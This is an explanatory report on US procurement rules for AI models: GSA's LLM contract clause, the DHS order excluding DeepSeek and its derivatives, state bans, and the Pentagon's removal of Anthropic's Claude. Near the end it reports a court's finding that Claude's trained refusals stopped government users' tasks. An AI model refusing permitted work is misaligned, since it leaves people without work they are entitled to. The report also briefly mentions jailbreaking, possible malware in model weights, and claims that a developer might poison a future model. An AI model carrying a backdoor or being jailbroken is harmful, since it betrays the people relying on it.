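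Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models as well as making chips, objected on behalf of model developers. A developer that releases its weights may have no contact with the government or its data, and it cannot sign a flow-down clause with every contractor that downloads them. Nvidia concluded that the draft would shut open models out of federal contracts. It attached a letter in which more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, argued that closed models are not inherently safe either and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, also called the flow-down to open-weight developers unworkable.

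Palantir, which builds other developers' models into the platform it sells, called it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that the seller of a platform could meet standards for models it does not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, argued that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content. BSA, a software trade association, wanted GSA to apply the clause to LLM developers and exempt most companies that merely deliver a service.

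Each side has a fair point about its own position, but GSA could not have given both what they wanted. With CaseReader, Larkfield would be exempt because it never sees a case file, and the integrator would be exempt because it did not train Heron, leaving no one responsible for the model. The sellers' argument is also weaker against disclosing which model they use than against guaranteeing how it behaves. Palantir cannot promise how another company's model will behave, but it chose the model and can tell the agency which one it is. The June draft included both requirements, and the companies' public objections focused mainly on guaranteeing behavior, which is the harder one to meet.

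### The October text

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect without formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the clause became effective on October 19, though contracting officers could use it earlier and may choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule's standard terms on November 6. Palantir had argued that GSA lacked the authority to make a government-wide rule and should withdraw the draft. The deviation postpones that dispute, since GSA still intends to conduct formal rulemaking, with another round of comments.

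| | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Assistant inside a word processor | No exemption | Exempt as a common commercial product | Covered if it meets that test |
| Foreign models | Banned | Permitted, with a duty to "maximize" American ones and limits on foreign control | No general ban; rules on origin and foreign control remain |
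| Companies below the main contractor | Any "service provider" | Four roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The October text widens the clause to expressly cover document and productivity tools that use an LLM. Under the June draft, Heron could have been part of the agency's office suite without triggering the clause. The October text does not apply where a contractor uses AI only in its own internal systems, or where the product has an LLM feature that the agency neither needs nor uses. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click.

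The main contractor has to pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data. It must use "best efforts" in its due diligence on those companies. It then has to demonstrate compliance by means of the flow-down terms, attestations from the subcontractors and a documented record of its inquiries. It has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation. The June draft set the same limit for any known failure to comply, however small.

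In the CaseReader purchase, the main contractor is the reseller. It may have no staff who can tell one model from another, so it will ask the integrator for an attestation and file it. This is still better than the exclusion clause described earlier, which requires a contractor to check only information it already has. If the signed attestation turns out to be false, the government can pursue the signer. But the reseller can report only the violations it learns about, and the attestation is limited to what the integrator knows about the model it downloaded.

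The October text replaces all four role definitions with a single definition of a subcontractor, which covers a firm that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. This is essentially what Nvidia had asked for. Its chief external affairs officer had written, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Contractors no longer have to decide whether a cloud company that hosts and adjusts a model is an operator, an integrator or both.

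The drawback is that the clause can miss a developer altogether. Larkfield published Heron's weights, but it handles no government data and is not a subcontractor. The clause would also miss a developer that keeps its weights private but licenses them to a cloud company and never sees customers' requests, as Anthropic now does for some models on Amazon's Bedrock. Following the data is a good way to find everyone who could leak a case file, but it does not reliably show who trained the model that summarised it.

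The 120-day disclosure, which was to name the company in each role, had also relied on the role definitions. Will's account of the October text mentions no equivalent list of models and companies. The contractor must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the government's "unbiased AI principles", and these may well identify the model. An agency that wants to be sure of getting the base model's name should ask for it in the order.

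Changing the model does not necessarily require a report either. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a "material change that materially increases" biased output, weakens the model's safeguards, or makes its answers less accurate or its performance worse. If the integrator replaced Heron with a model that scored better on everything, it could reasonably conclude that this duty did not apply. The seller also makes the comparison itself, and it is unlikely to think a model it has just chosen is worse. The government has some protection because it can run its own automated tests and suspend use of the LLM at any time, but it would have to know when to test again.

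### Three kinds of open model

The October text distinguishes three kinds of openness, and the differences between them determine how far the rules on foreign origin apply. A "fully open model" is an LLM whose design, weights, code and datasets are available for public inspection. An "open-weight model" has public weights, but its training code and data are not public. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which covers any model with downloadable weights. An "open-LLM component" is a part of an LLM that is free, open-source software, available as source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it.

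The contractor must pass the rules on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control down to its subcontractors for an open-weight model, but not for a fully open model or an open-LLM component. Kimi K2.5 and the DeepSeek models are open-weight because their developers have not published the training data, so GSA has kept the origin rules for the models that worry American officials most. Nvidia and its co-signatories got relief for the publishers of open weights, who rarely handle government data, but not for the contractors that use those weights.

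There is a sensible case for treating fully open models differently from open-weight ones. Outsiders can examine a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering and could in principle repeat the training, while with an open-weight model they can only study the trained model. Fully open models are scarce, and few compete with the best open-weight ones, so the exemption may not matter much for now.

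It leaves some cases uncovered. Apertus, for example, is a Swiss model whose developers set out to publish everything. If a subcontractor built a product on it, the main contractor would still be responsible for the clause but would not have the subcontractor's promise about foreign origin. Nobody would necessarily tell the agency that the model was Swiss. That is harmless in itself, but the same could happen with a fully open model from China. If an integrator retrains Apertus on private pension records, the resulting model is no longer fully open and the origin rules should apply to it, but they will only if the integrator notices that retraining has changed the model's category.

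Borrowed parts are harder to classify. Naver's entry in the Korean contest used an encoder whose weights came from Alibaba. An encoder on its own is not an LLM, so it doesn't fit GSA's definition of an open-weight model. It may not be an open-LLM component either, because weights are not source code in the ordinary sense. GSA probably meant the component exemption for ordinary software, such as the programs that load and run a model. A contractor with a permissively licensed Chinese encoder would have an incentive to read the exemption more broadly.

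### How critics received the final clause

GSA gave the sellers only part of what they wanted. The main contractor still has to implement the clause, so Palantir remains responsible for arrangements that involve other developers' models, although it now has to use its best efforts to check its suppliers. If the government ends a contract for cause, GSA also now limits what the contractor must pay towards shutting the system down to 25% of the affected order. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond when Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) asked for their views of the result, and Microsoft declined to comment.

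GSA conceded more on ideology. The earlier drafts required contractors to follow "unbiased AI principles" and keep partisan judgements out of a model's answers. In the October text, GSA asks for "reasonable efforts" to make the LLM prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thought the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still concerned because the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody has defined. Such a vague test could let officials remove a model they dislike, whatever its origin.

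### China's registers and Canada's supplier list

China links products to models much more directly, though for a different purpose. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must assess the service's security and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator publishes the names of the models and the companies that filed them. An app that calls a filed model directly, such as through an API, goes through a shorter registration with the regulator's local office. In January 2025, the regulator reported that 302 services had completed the full filing and that 105 apps or features had registered in 2024.

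The app must also show its users the name and filing number of the model it uses, either in a prominent place or on its product page. If the pensions agency were Chinese and CaseReader were a public app calling Heron, anyone could read Heron's number on the product page and look up Larkfield in the register. When a company switches models, the number on its page becomes wrong, which an inspector can easily check. American buyers have no comparable public link between a product and its model.

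The Chinese system mainly controls the AI output that reaches the public and does not cover tools that an organisation uses only internally, so it is not a procurement list. It also requires a government to decide which models the public may use, which few democracies would accept. But linking products to their models does not require censorship. GSA could give each model an identifier and require sellers to include it in their catalogue entries, without judging the model.

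Canada's list is much closer to an ordinary list of vendors. In 2019 the federal government published a list of 73 companies that it had pre-qualified to supply AI services, sorted into bands by the size of contract they could bid for. Companies had to show relevant experience and an ability to handle the ethical side of AI. A department could then invite several of them to compete without checking their qualifications again. The list did not identify the models they would use, and a company could replace every model it sold without affecting its place on the list.

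Even China's register traces a product back only one step, to the name under which a company filed its model. The public entry has no field for a base model. If Rakuten had filed Rakuten AI 3.0 there, every app that called it could have displayed the correct name and number, and users would still not have learned of any connection with DeepSeek.

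## How exclusion lists reach models inside other companies' products

Approval lists seldom record which model is inside a product, so an official who later wants to remove a model can't look up which products contain it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran into this problem in 2026, when it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek and other companies' products built on it from their systems. DHS acted under a 2018 law that Congress wrote with suppliers of equipment and software in mind. The phrase the order used for the other companies' products has no settled meaning in law or engineering.

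### The 2018 law

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) created the council that recommends exclusions. Its members come from seven agencies, including GSA, DHS and the Pentagon. People inside or outside government can refer a supplier to the council, according to Inside Government Contracts, and the council can use both public and non-public information. If the council recommends action, the company it names gets a notice and has 30 days to object. DHS, the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence can then issue the order, depending on which agencies the order covers. An exclusion order bars a company or product from future purchases, and a removal order takes it out of systems that agencies already run. The company has 60 days to challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

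The 2018 law covers products and services with "embedded or incidental" information technology, which is broad enough to include a model inside a word processor. The council can issue exclusion orders, and another part of the law lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* records that the Pentagon used this second power, together with a separate defence statute, when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026.

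The first FASCSA order, against Acronis, was fairly easy to obey because Acronis sells backup and security software under its own name. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that the order excluded Acronis, its parent and its affiliates from intelligence agencies' purchases and required contractors to remove Acronis products. The order took effect on July 11, 2025, but the government did not publish it until September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). For two months, a contractor could have searched SAM.gov without finding it. For the reasons behind the order, the public entry, which Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces, refers readers to a notice that Acronis received and to an announcement on a classified network.

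An order binds agencies directly, but contractors' duties come through their contracts. According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, organisations outside government need not remove anything unless an order applies to federal contractors and subcontractors. When one does, PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains, the standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, forbids a contractor to provide an excluded product or use one in performing the contract. So a consultancy that has never sold DeepSeek could break an order by using it to draft a report for an agency.

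A contractor that finds an excluded product through its "reasonable inquiry", or learns of one from a subcontractor, must report the product, the supplier and the order to the contracting officer within three business days. Within ten business days after that, it must describe what it has done about the problem and how it will prevent another.

Contractors also have to decide what counts as use. National Law Review's advice on the Acronis order tells companies to check whether they use Acronis products and then whether that use relates to a federal contract. The second question can be hard to answer if a company backs up every office computer with the same program, including the two it uses for government work. The same question arises when all of a company's programmers share an AI assistant.

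The clause is also becoming harder to find. DHS has merged 14 security provisions and clauses into four as part of an overhaul of federal purchasing rules. OPM, the government's personnel agency, lists a new provision, 52.240-90, that replaces several older declarations required of bidders. The duties under the 2018 law remain, but a contractor that searches a new contract for "52.204-30" may not find them.

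### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which lists July 24, 2026 as its original release date. DHS filed it for publication on October 19, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026), and it appeared in the Federal Register the next day. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the text at length. The order applies to federal civilian agencies, except in their national security systems and the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. It does not restrict private use, as Udinmwen notes.

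Agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, and must immediately remove these products from their systems or seek an exception. The purchasing ban also covers agencies' approved-product lists, service providers' equipment lists and online markets, so officials have to use the exclusion list to edit their approval lists. Searching a catalogue for "DeepSeek" takes a few minutes and would find DeepSeek's own app. If the integrator had built CaseReader by retraining DeepSeek's weights instead of Heron's, the search would still miss it, because the catalogue gives only the product's name and its maker.

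The removal command also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". According to Bot Mutiny, the purchasing command does not mention these. Read literally, the two commands would let an agency buy such a product and then require the agency to remove it. DHS presumably meant both commands to cover the same things, and a sensible purchasing officer would not rely on the omission.

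An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to mission-critical work, and describe any alternative safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, approves or rejects the request. Counted from July 24, the 60 days ended on September 22, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. Agencies may well have received the order in July, but a vendor that first read it in October could have been too late to ask its customer to apply.

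Most of the risks that DHS cites come from DeepSeek's own app and servers. The servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence services wide access to private companies' systems. DeepSeek collects personal information when people create accounts, and it may track their devices. Government staff or vendors who type sensitive material into the app may be sending it to China. Outside researchers also found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone version. An American company that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers could avoid all of these risks.

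DHS gives one reason that would still apply to the American company: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." This sentence is the main basis for the ban on other companies' products. But the sources that Bot Mutiny picks out from the order's footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy and an analysis of its iPhone app, and neither is evidence about the model's weights.

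Until agencies have finished removing DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep more logs and flag unusual activity. These measures could catch a connection to DeepSeek's servers in China. They would probably miss a copy of DeepSeek's model running on rented computers in Ohio, because the network log would show only a connection to an American cloud company.

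### Six products and one phrase

The Acronis order, as the law firms describe it, covered only products that Acronis itself provides. DHS wanted to go further with DeepSeek, but it chose two imprecise terms. "Developed using" normally describes how a product was made rather than what it contains. "Implementation" could mean DeepSeek's app, a copy of its weights running on anyone's computer, or code that follows its published design.

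News reports differ on what DHS's phrase "developed using" covers. A Reuters story published by KSL, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, describes the order as covering third-party services "using" the model. That would include a product that sends requests to DeepSeek, but not one whose developers used DeepSeek only while building it. EconoTimes keeps DHS's wording, which could include both.

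The table applies the order to six products. Its judgements are about the wording and the risks DHS cites, and CISA could read the phrase differently.

| Product | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Clearly in | DeepSeek makes it and runs it |
| DeepSeek's weights, run by a US host | Clearly in | The weights are DeepSeek's product, whoever runs them |
| A US company's retrained version | Clearly in | The company made it from DeepSeek's weights |
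| A small model that another company distilled from DeepSeek | Undecided | DeepSeek's answers helped train it, but it contains none of DeepSeek's weights |
| Software whose code DeepSeek helped write | Undecided, probably out | The words fit, but the software neither contains DeepSeek nor contacts it |
| A router that sometimes calls DeepSeek | In while it can do so | The agency is using DeepSeek for some requests; switching DeepSeek off may or may not be enough |

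None of the six is clearly outside the order. The US host has a reasonable complaint, since its customers' data never goes to China. But the order covers DeepSeek's products, and a model that DeepSeek trained and published is its product on any ordinary reading. If the weights contained something malicious, the host would have copied that too. An agency that trusts the host has grounds to request an exception, but it can't assume the order doesn't apply.

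"Developed using" fits the retrained version best. The phrase would cover Rakuten AI 3.0 if, as the evidence suggests, that model contains DeepSeek V3's weights, and it sets no limit on retraining beyond which a model stops counting as DeepSeek's. A company that copied DeepSeek's published design but trained its own weights from scratch would be a harder case, because it would have used DeepSeek's ideas, which may or may not count as an "implementation", but none of its trained weights.

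With distillation, it matters who trained the new model. DeepSeek has published small models made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and those are plainly its products. If an American company does the same, it has used DeepSeek to develop a model, but the new model contains none of DeepSeek's weights and sends nothing to China. Training on DeepSeek's answers could pass on a bias, but not hidden software in DeepSeek's files. It is also hard to say where the rule would stop, because a developer may pick up some of DeepSeek's answers from the internet by accident.

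Software that DeepSeek helped write fits the ban's literal wording very well but its purpose poorly. DeepSeek might have left a security hole in the code, but reviewers can look for that as they would in code a person wrote. Few companies could tell an agency which lines came from which AI assistant, and almost none could do so for the open-source code they build on. DHS probably didn't intend to ban all such software. However, the standard clause separately forbids using an excluded product in contract work, which would cover a contractor having DeepSeek write code under a federal contract.

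Suppose the router in the pensions agency's assistant sends nine case files to Heron and the tenth to DeepSeek. The agency is using DeepSeek for the tenth file, and the order has no exemption for occasional use. Turning DeepSeek off for federal customers may not fix this, because the seller may have tuned the router by comparing DeepSeek's answers with other models'. In that case, strictly speaking, the seller used DeepSeek to develop the router. A reasonable official would still accept the change if logs showed that the router had stopped sending requests to DeepSeek.

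### Bans on apps, services and developers

State governments wrote much narrower rules in early 2025. Texas acted first, and Governor Greg Abbott objected to "data-harvesting AI". According to Inside Global Tech, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York then banned DeepSeek's application from state-managed devices and networks, a day before Virginia issued a similar order. The US Commerce Department told its staff not to open "any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek", as SC Media reported in *DeepSeek prohibited across US Commerce Department bureaus*. FDD, a Washington think tank, also lists bans on government use, or warnings about it, in the Czech Republic, Australia, South Korea, Italy, Taiwan and the Netherlands (FDD 2025).

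An employee can obey a ban on an app without knowing anything about models, and an IT department can enforce it by blocking the app and a few web addresses. But such a ban may not address all the reasons for it. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed executive order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists the flaws that Virginia's governor cited: unencrypted data transmission, a failure to block harmful prompts, and vulnerability to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The app handles encryption, but the other two flaws depend at least partly on the model, so they could remain when an American host runs the same weights, where a ban on DeepSeek's app would not apply.

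Congress addressed DeepSeek in December 2025 in two provisions, one for intelligence agencies and one for the Pentagon. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the intelligence provision bars "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" from national security systems, including those that contractors operate. The word "successor" would stop DeepSeek from bringing its own app back under a new name, but it does little about an unrelated company that renames the weights. The Pentagon provision covers AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, and also limits what contractors may use in their work for the department. A copy of a DeepSeek model on an American computer is still AI that DeepSeek developed. Whether the provision covers a version that an American company has retrained is debatable, because that company did the latest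 part of the development.

One Senate bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer or a company that High Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The No Adversarial AI Act would go much further and restrict federal use of AI from companies based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the committee's chair, Representative John Moolenaar, welcomed the DHS order and said that his bill would extend it to "all foreign adversary AI models". Congress had not yet passed the bill.

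The rules differ most in how they treat DeepSeek's weights once another company has them.

| Rule | DeepSeek's app | Weights run by a US host | US company's retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order | In | In | In |
| New York's ban | In | Out | Out |
| Intelligence provision | In | Probably out | Probably out |
| Pentagon provision | In | In | Undecided |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | In | In | Undecided |

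Moolenaar's bill would require the FASCSA council to publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*. The other rules lack this feature, which would at least give buyers model names to ask their suppliers about. But the list could fall behind between updates. Cursor was selling a retrained Kimi K2.5 in March 2026, and Moonshot had published Kimi K3 by July. The list would also need to include derivatives, or Composer 2 would pass as an unlisted American model.

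### Alibaba and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it believes are linked to China's armed forces or help them acquire civilian technology. Being listed did not originally stop the Pentagon from buying from a company, but Congress added a purchasing ban in December 2023. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew a contract with a listed company or one that it controls. From June 30, 2027, the ban extends to listed companies' goods and services that the Pentagon buys through third parties.

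Alibaba develops Qwen, a family of open-weight models that many other companies retrain. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new version of the list that included Alibaba, then withdrew it the same day. A contractor with Qwen in its product needs to check the latest official notice, since news reports from that week could be misleading.

Even when Alibaba is on the list, the purchasing ban probably does not cover Qwen weights inside an American product. Congress exempted components, which procurement law defines as items that the government receives as part of an end item or of another component. If the integrator had built CaseReader on Qwen and sold it to a Pentagon office, the weights would look very much like a component of CaseReader. A lawyer could reply that an online service is not an "end item", or that a retrained model is nearly the whole product rather than a part of it. But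 Congress wanted to spare manufacturers from tracing every small part, and a software company would surely ask for the same treatment.

If that reading is right, the ban covers the purchases least likely to happen. Few Pentagon offices would order a model from Alibaba's cloud, but one might well buy an American company's product without knowing that it contains Qwen. The list does little to help buyers find Alibaba's models in such products, though it still puts pressure on Alibaba by closing off direct sales and damaging its reputation.

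### How wide should the wording be?

The case for wording exclusion lists broadly is that anyone can rename a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models, and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The two chairmen warn that someone can download a model once, then adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. They think such a model can take months to replace and is far harder to trace than Huawei equipment.

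If DHS had banned only products with DeepSeek's name on them, a company could have downloaded the weights and offered them to an agency under a new name the same day, without DeepSeek's involvement or even its knowledge. DHS could have added the new name to its order only after another round of notices and objections, and by then there might have been several more. An order that covers the weights under any name removes the legal benefit of renaming them. It also gives an integrator a reason to ask about a model's origin before building a product on it, when switching to another model is still easy.

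The argument against wide wording is that agencies and contractors cannot remove models they cannot find. The committees' first finding is that much of the use of Chinese models in the American economy is hard to track, and it is not clear why agencies or their contractors would be better at tracking it. The reseller that supplies CaseReader only has to search its own records, so DHS would not know how many products its very broad ban had missed.

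A wide ban can discourage sellers from finding out which models their products contain. A contractor that asks its suppliers detailed questions may discover DeepSeek and lose a sale, while a competitor that asks nothing has no information to search. Cursor named Kimi as its base model after a user had found it, and a wide ban on Chinese models would make other companies more reluctant to disclose theirs. A wide ban can also be unfair. The 2018 law entitles a company that the council names to notice and a chance to object, but an integrator whose product falls under "developed using DeepSeek implementations" may learn of the order only from the news.

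DHS could keep most of the benefit with more precise wording. Rebranded products use the original model's weights, whereas the searches least likely to succeed would be for distilled answers and AI-written code. An order could cover any product that contains DeepSeek's weights, or weights made from them by further training, merging or compression, and any service that can send agency data to a DeepSeek model. It would then apply to the app, the American host, the retrained version and the router, but not to the distilled model or the AI-assisted software. Agencies would lose some protection against biases that pass through distillation, but they could test for those directly.

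Better wording would not help a reseller whose supplier hides the base model or never knew it. That reseller needs a requirement that each company supplying a model state in writing which weights it started from. GSA's October clause already makes contractors collect attestations from the subcontractors that handle government data, so those attestations could include the base model's name.

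## The Pentagon's removal of Claude from its suppliers' products

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove Anthropic's Claude from its own systems and from the products its suppliers sold it. Defence contractors had to sign statements about Anthropic's models in their products several months before GSA's October clause took effect. This effort is the fullest test so far of removing one developer's models from a large supply chain. It was easier in one respect than removing DeepSeek's models would be, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so a supplier can use Claude only through Anthropic or a company that has an agreement with it.

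The removal began with a disagreement over contract terms. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a model could pick a target and launch the weapon itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted terms that allowed every lawful use. In his view, the president and the American people decide what the armed forces do, and no supplier should be able to veto military operations. Anthropic replied that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and its chief executive, Dario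 Amodei, refused the day before.

### From a social media post to a deadline

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even in its civilian business.

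Civilian agencies quickly cut off their visible uses of Claude. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and OPM blocked access to Claude. DHS leaders asked for firewall blocks. State Department staff were also to remove Anthropic from contracts in which it was a subcontractor ("strip them out as a sub"). The health department told its employees to "understand dependencies", which was harder because they had to find out what would stop working without Claude.

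Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on March 3, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. No American company had received this label before, according to *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown. (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, and from the lists and online markets it buys from. She also wanted the ban written into all current and future contracts with defence companies. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* dates her memo to March 6, but the court dates it to March 5.

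Davies issued a second memo on April 2. It was almost identical to the first, according to Breaking Defense, but she no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", and she restarted the 180 days. She probably changed the wording because a week earlier Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had temporarily blocked one of the two legal designations behind the ban. Lin had left the Pentagon free to move to other AI companies, so an order that only told staff to remove the software was easier to defend than one that repeated the accusation.

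| Instruction | Issued | Removal due |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | February 27 | August 27 |
| Davies's first memo | March 6 | September 2 |
| Davies's second memo | April 2 | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice | July 9 | September 1 |

Passing the order down took much of this time. The Air Force didn't issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until May 21. Its research laboratory notified contractors on July 9, 98 days into the 180, although it had contacted some of them earlier. Contractors had until August 1 to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems and until September 1 to remove them. The laboratory set the removal deadline before the Pentagon's own to leave time to process the paperwork and change contracts. A contractor that first heard from the laboratory in July had just over three weeks to search its systems and ask its suppliers.

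### What contractors had to sign

The Pentagon didn't give contractors a standard form. The law firm Mayer Brown found that agencies, and even offices within the same agency, were sending requests with different deadlines, scopes and wording. On some, the company only had to tick a box to confirm that it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products on a particular contract. The firm had seen one form so badly drafted that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box.

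Main contractors then wrote their own versions for their subcontractors. In a typical questionnaire, they asked whether the subcontractor used Claude, delivered anything powered by it, had suppliers that used it, or planned to use it. In some versions, the subcontractor had to either certify a "verified absence" of Anthropic's products after auditing its internal systems and its suppliers, or admit to using them and attach a plan for removing them by a fixed date. A company that supplied several main contractors could receive several different forms in the same week.

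Many of the questionnaires cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. The Act punishes deliberate falsehoods, so an honest mistake should not lead to prosecution. But a company that certified an audit it never did could be prosecuted, and Mayer Brown warned that even a careless answer could be risky. The firm advised contractors to state exactly which contracts and systems they had checked, and to certify no more than that.

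This advice makes sense for each company, but it makes the answers less useful to the Pentagon. A contractor's "no" might mean that Claude was nowhere in the company, or only that it was not in the product delivered under one contract. An official who added up the answers would not know how much of the supply chain contractors had searched. Some requests also went beyond the underlying contracts, a few of which lacked the relevant security clause, so careful contractors had good reason to answer narrowly.

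An audit of lower-tier suppliers also depends on what those suppliers report. Suppose a company that makes aircraft maintenance software buys a document-search tool from a smaller firm, and the tool sends difficult questions to Claude through that firm's servers. The company can search its own code for Anthropic's name and find nothing, so it has to ask the smaller firm, which may have to ask its own supplier. One careless answer could make the audit wrong, and so could a software update the following week.

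Removal could also cost the government money. Mayer Brown suggested that contractors record the extra work if they had to replace Claude with something slower or more expensive, because that work might justify a higher price or a later delivery date.

### Where Claude was hard to find or replace

Simply taking an inventory could be complicated, Breaking Defense warned, because so many software companies subcontract to each other or work as partners.

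Office software was one place where removing Claude was difficult. An administrator can block Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but has to know that the option exists and apply it to the right staff. Microsoft concluded that it could keep selling products containing Claude to customers other than the Pentagon, so contractors could not wait for Microsoft to remove Claude for everyone. A company with both defence and civilian customers had to separate the two kinds of work itself, often among employees who used the same software for both.

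Coding tools were a harder problem, for the same reason as with DeepSeek. A finished program can include code that Claude wrote without containing Claude or connecting to it. Trade associations told the court in San Francisco that their members faced "a compliance crisis" and had no clear guidance about "Anthropic-assisted work product" in what they sold.

Officials knew that Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a data platform the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. The difficulty here was replacing Claude without disrupting that work. According to the court's order, cloud companies and the Pentagon test the security and behaviour of each new version of Claude before the military can use it. A model from another developer would presumably need at least as much testing. People who used Claude on military systems estimated that recertifying the replacements would take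 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as Davies had allowed.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording. Congress passed section 3252 of the defence statutes in 2010. It concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The 2018 Act, which lets an agency head exclude a supplier, covers acts by "any person", and its list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Lin's order in March blocked the one under section 3252. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other, and referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department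 of War*.

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation on August 27. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as hacking and found that a company does not become a potential saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had known about the restrictions for two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand, and had not seriously considered less drastic measures. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

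The government changed its account of the danger during the case. In March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that the company might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so the remaining issue was whether the Pentagon could trust the company.

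On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and noted that its restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The majority decided that Anthropic's motives did not matter, because "manipulate" can simply mean to operate or control something skilfully. It was enough that Anthropic shaped Claude in a way that could deny the Pentagon a function it wanted.

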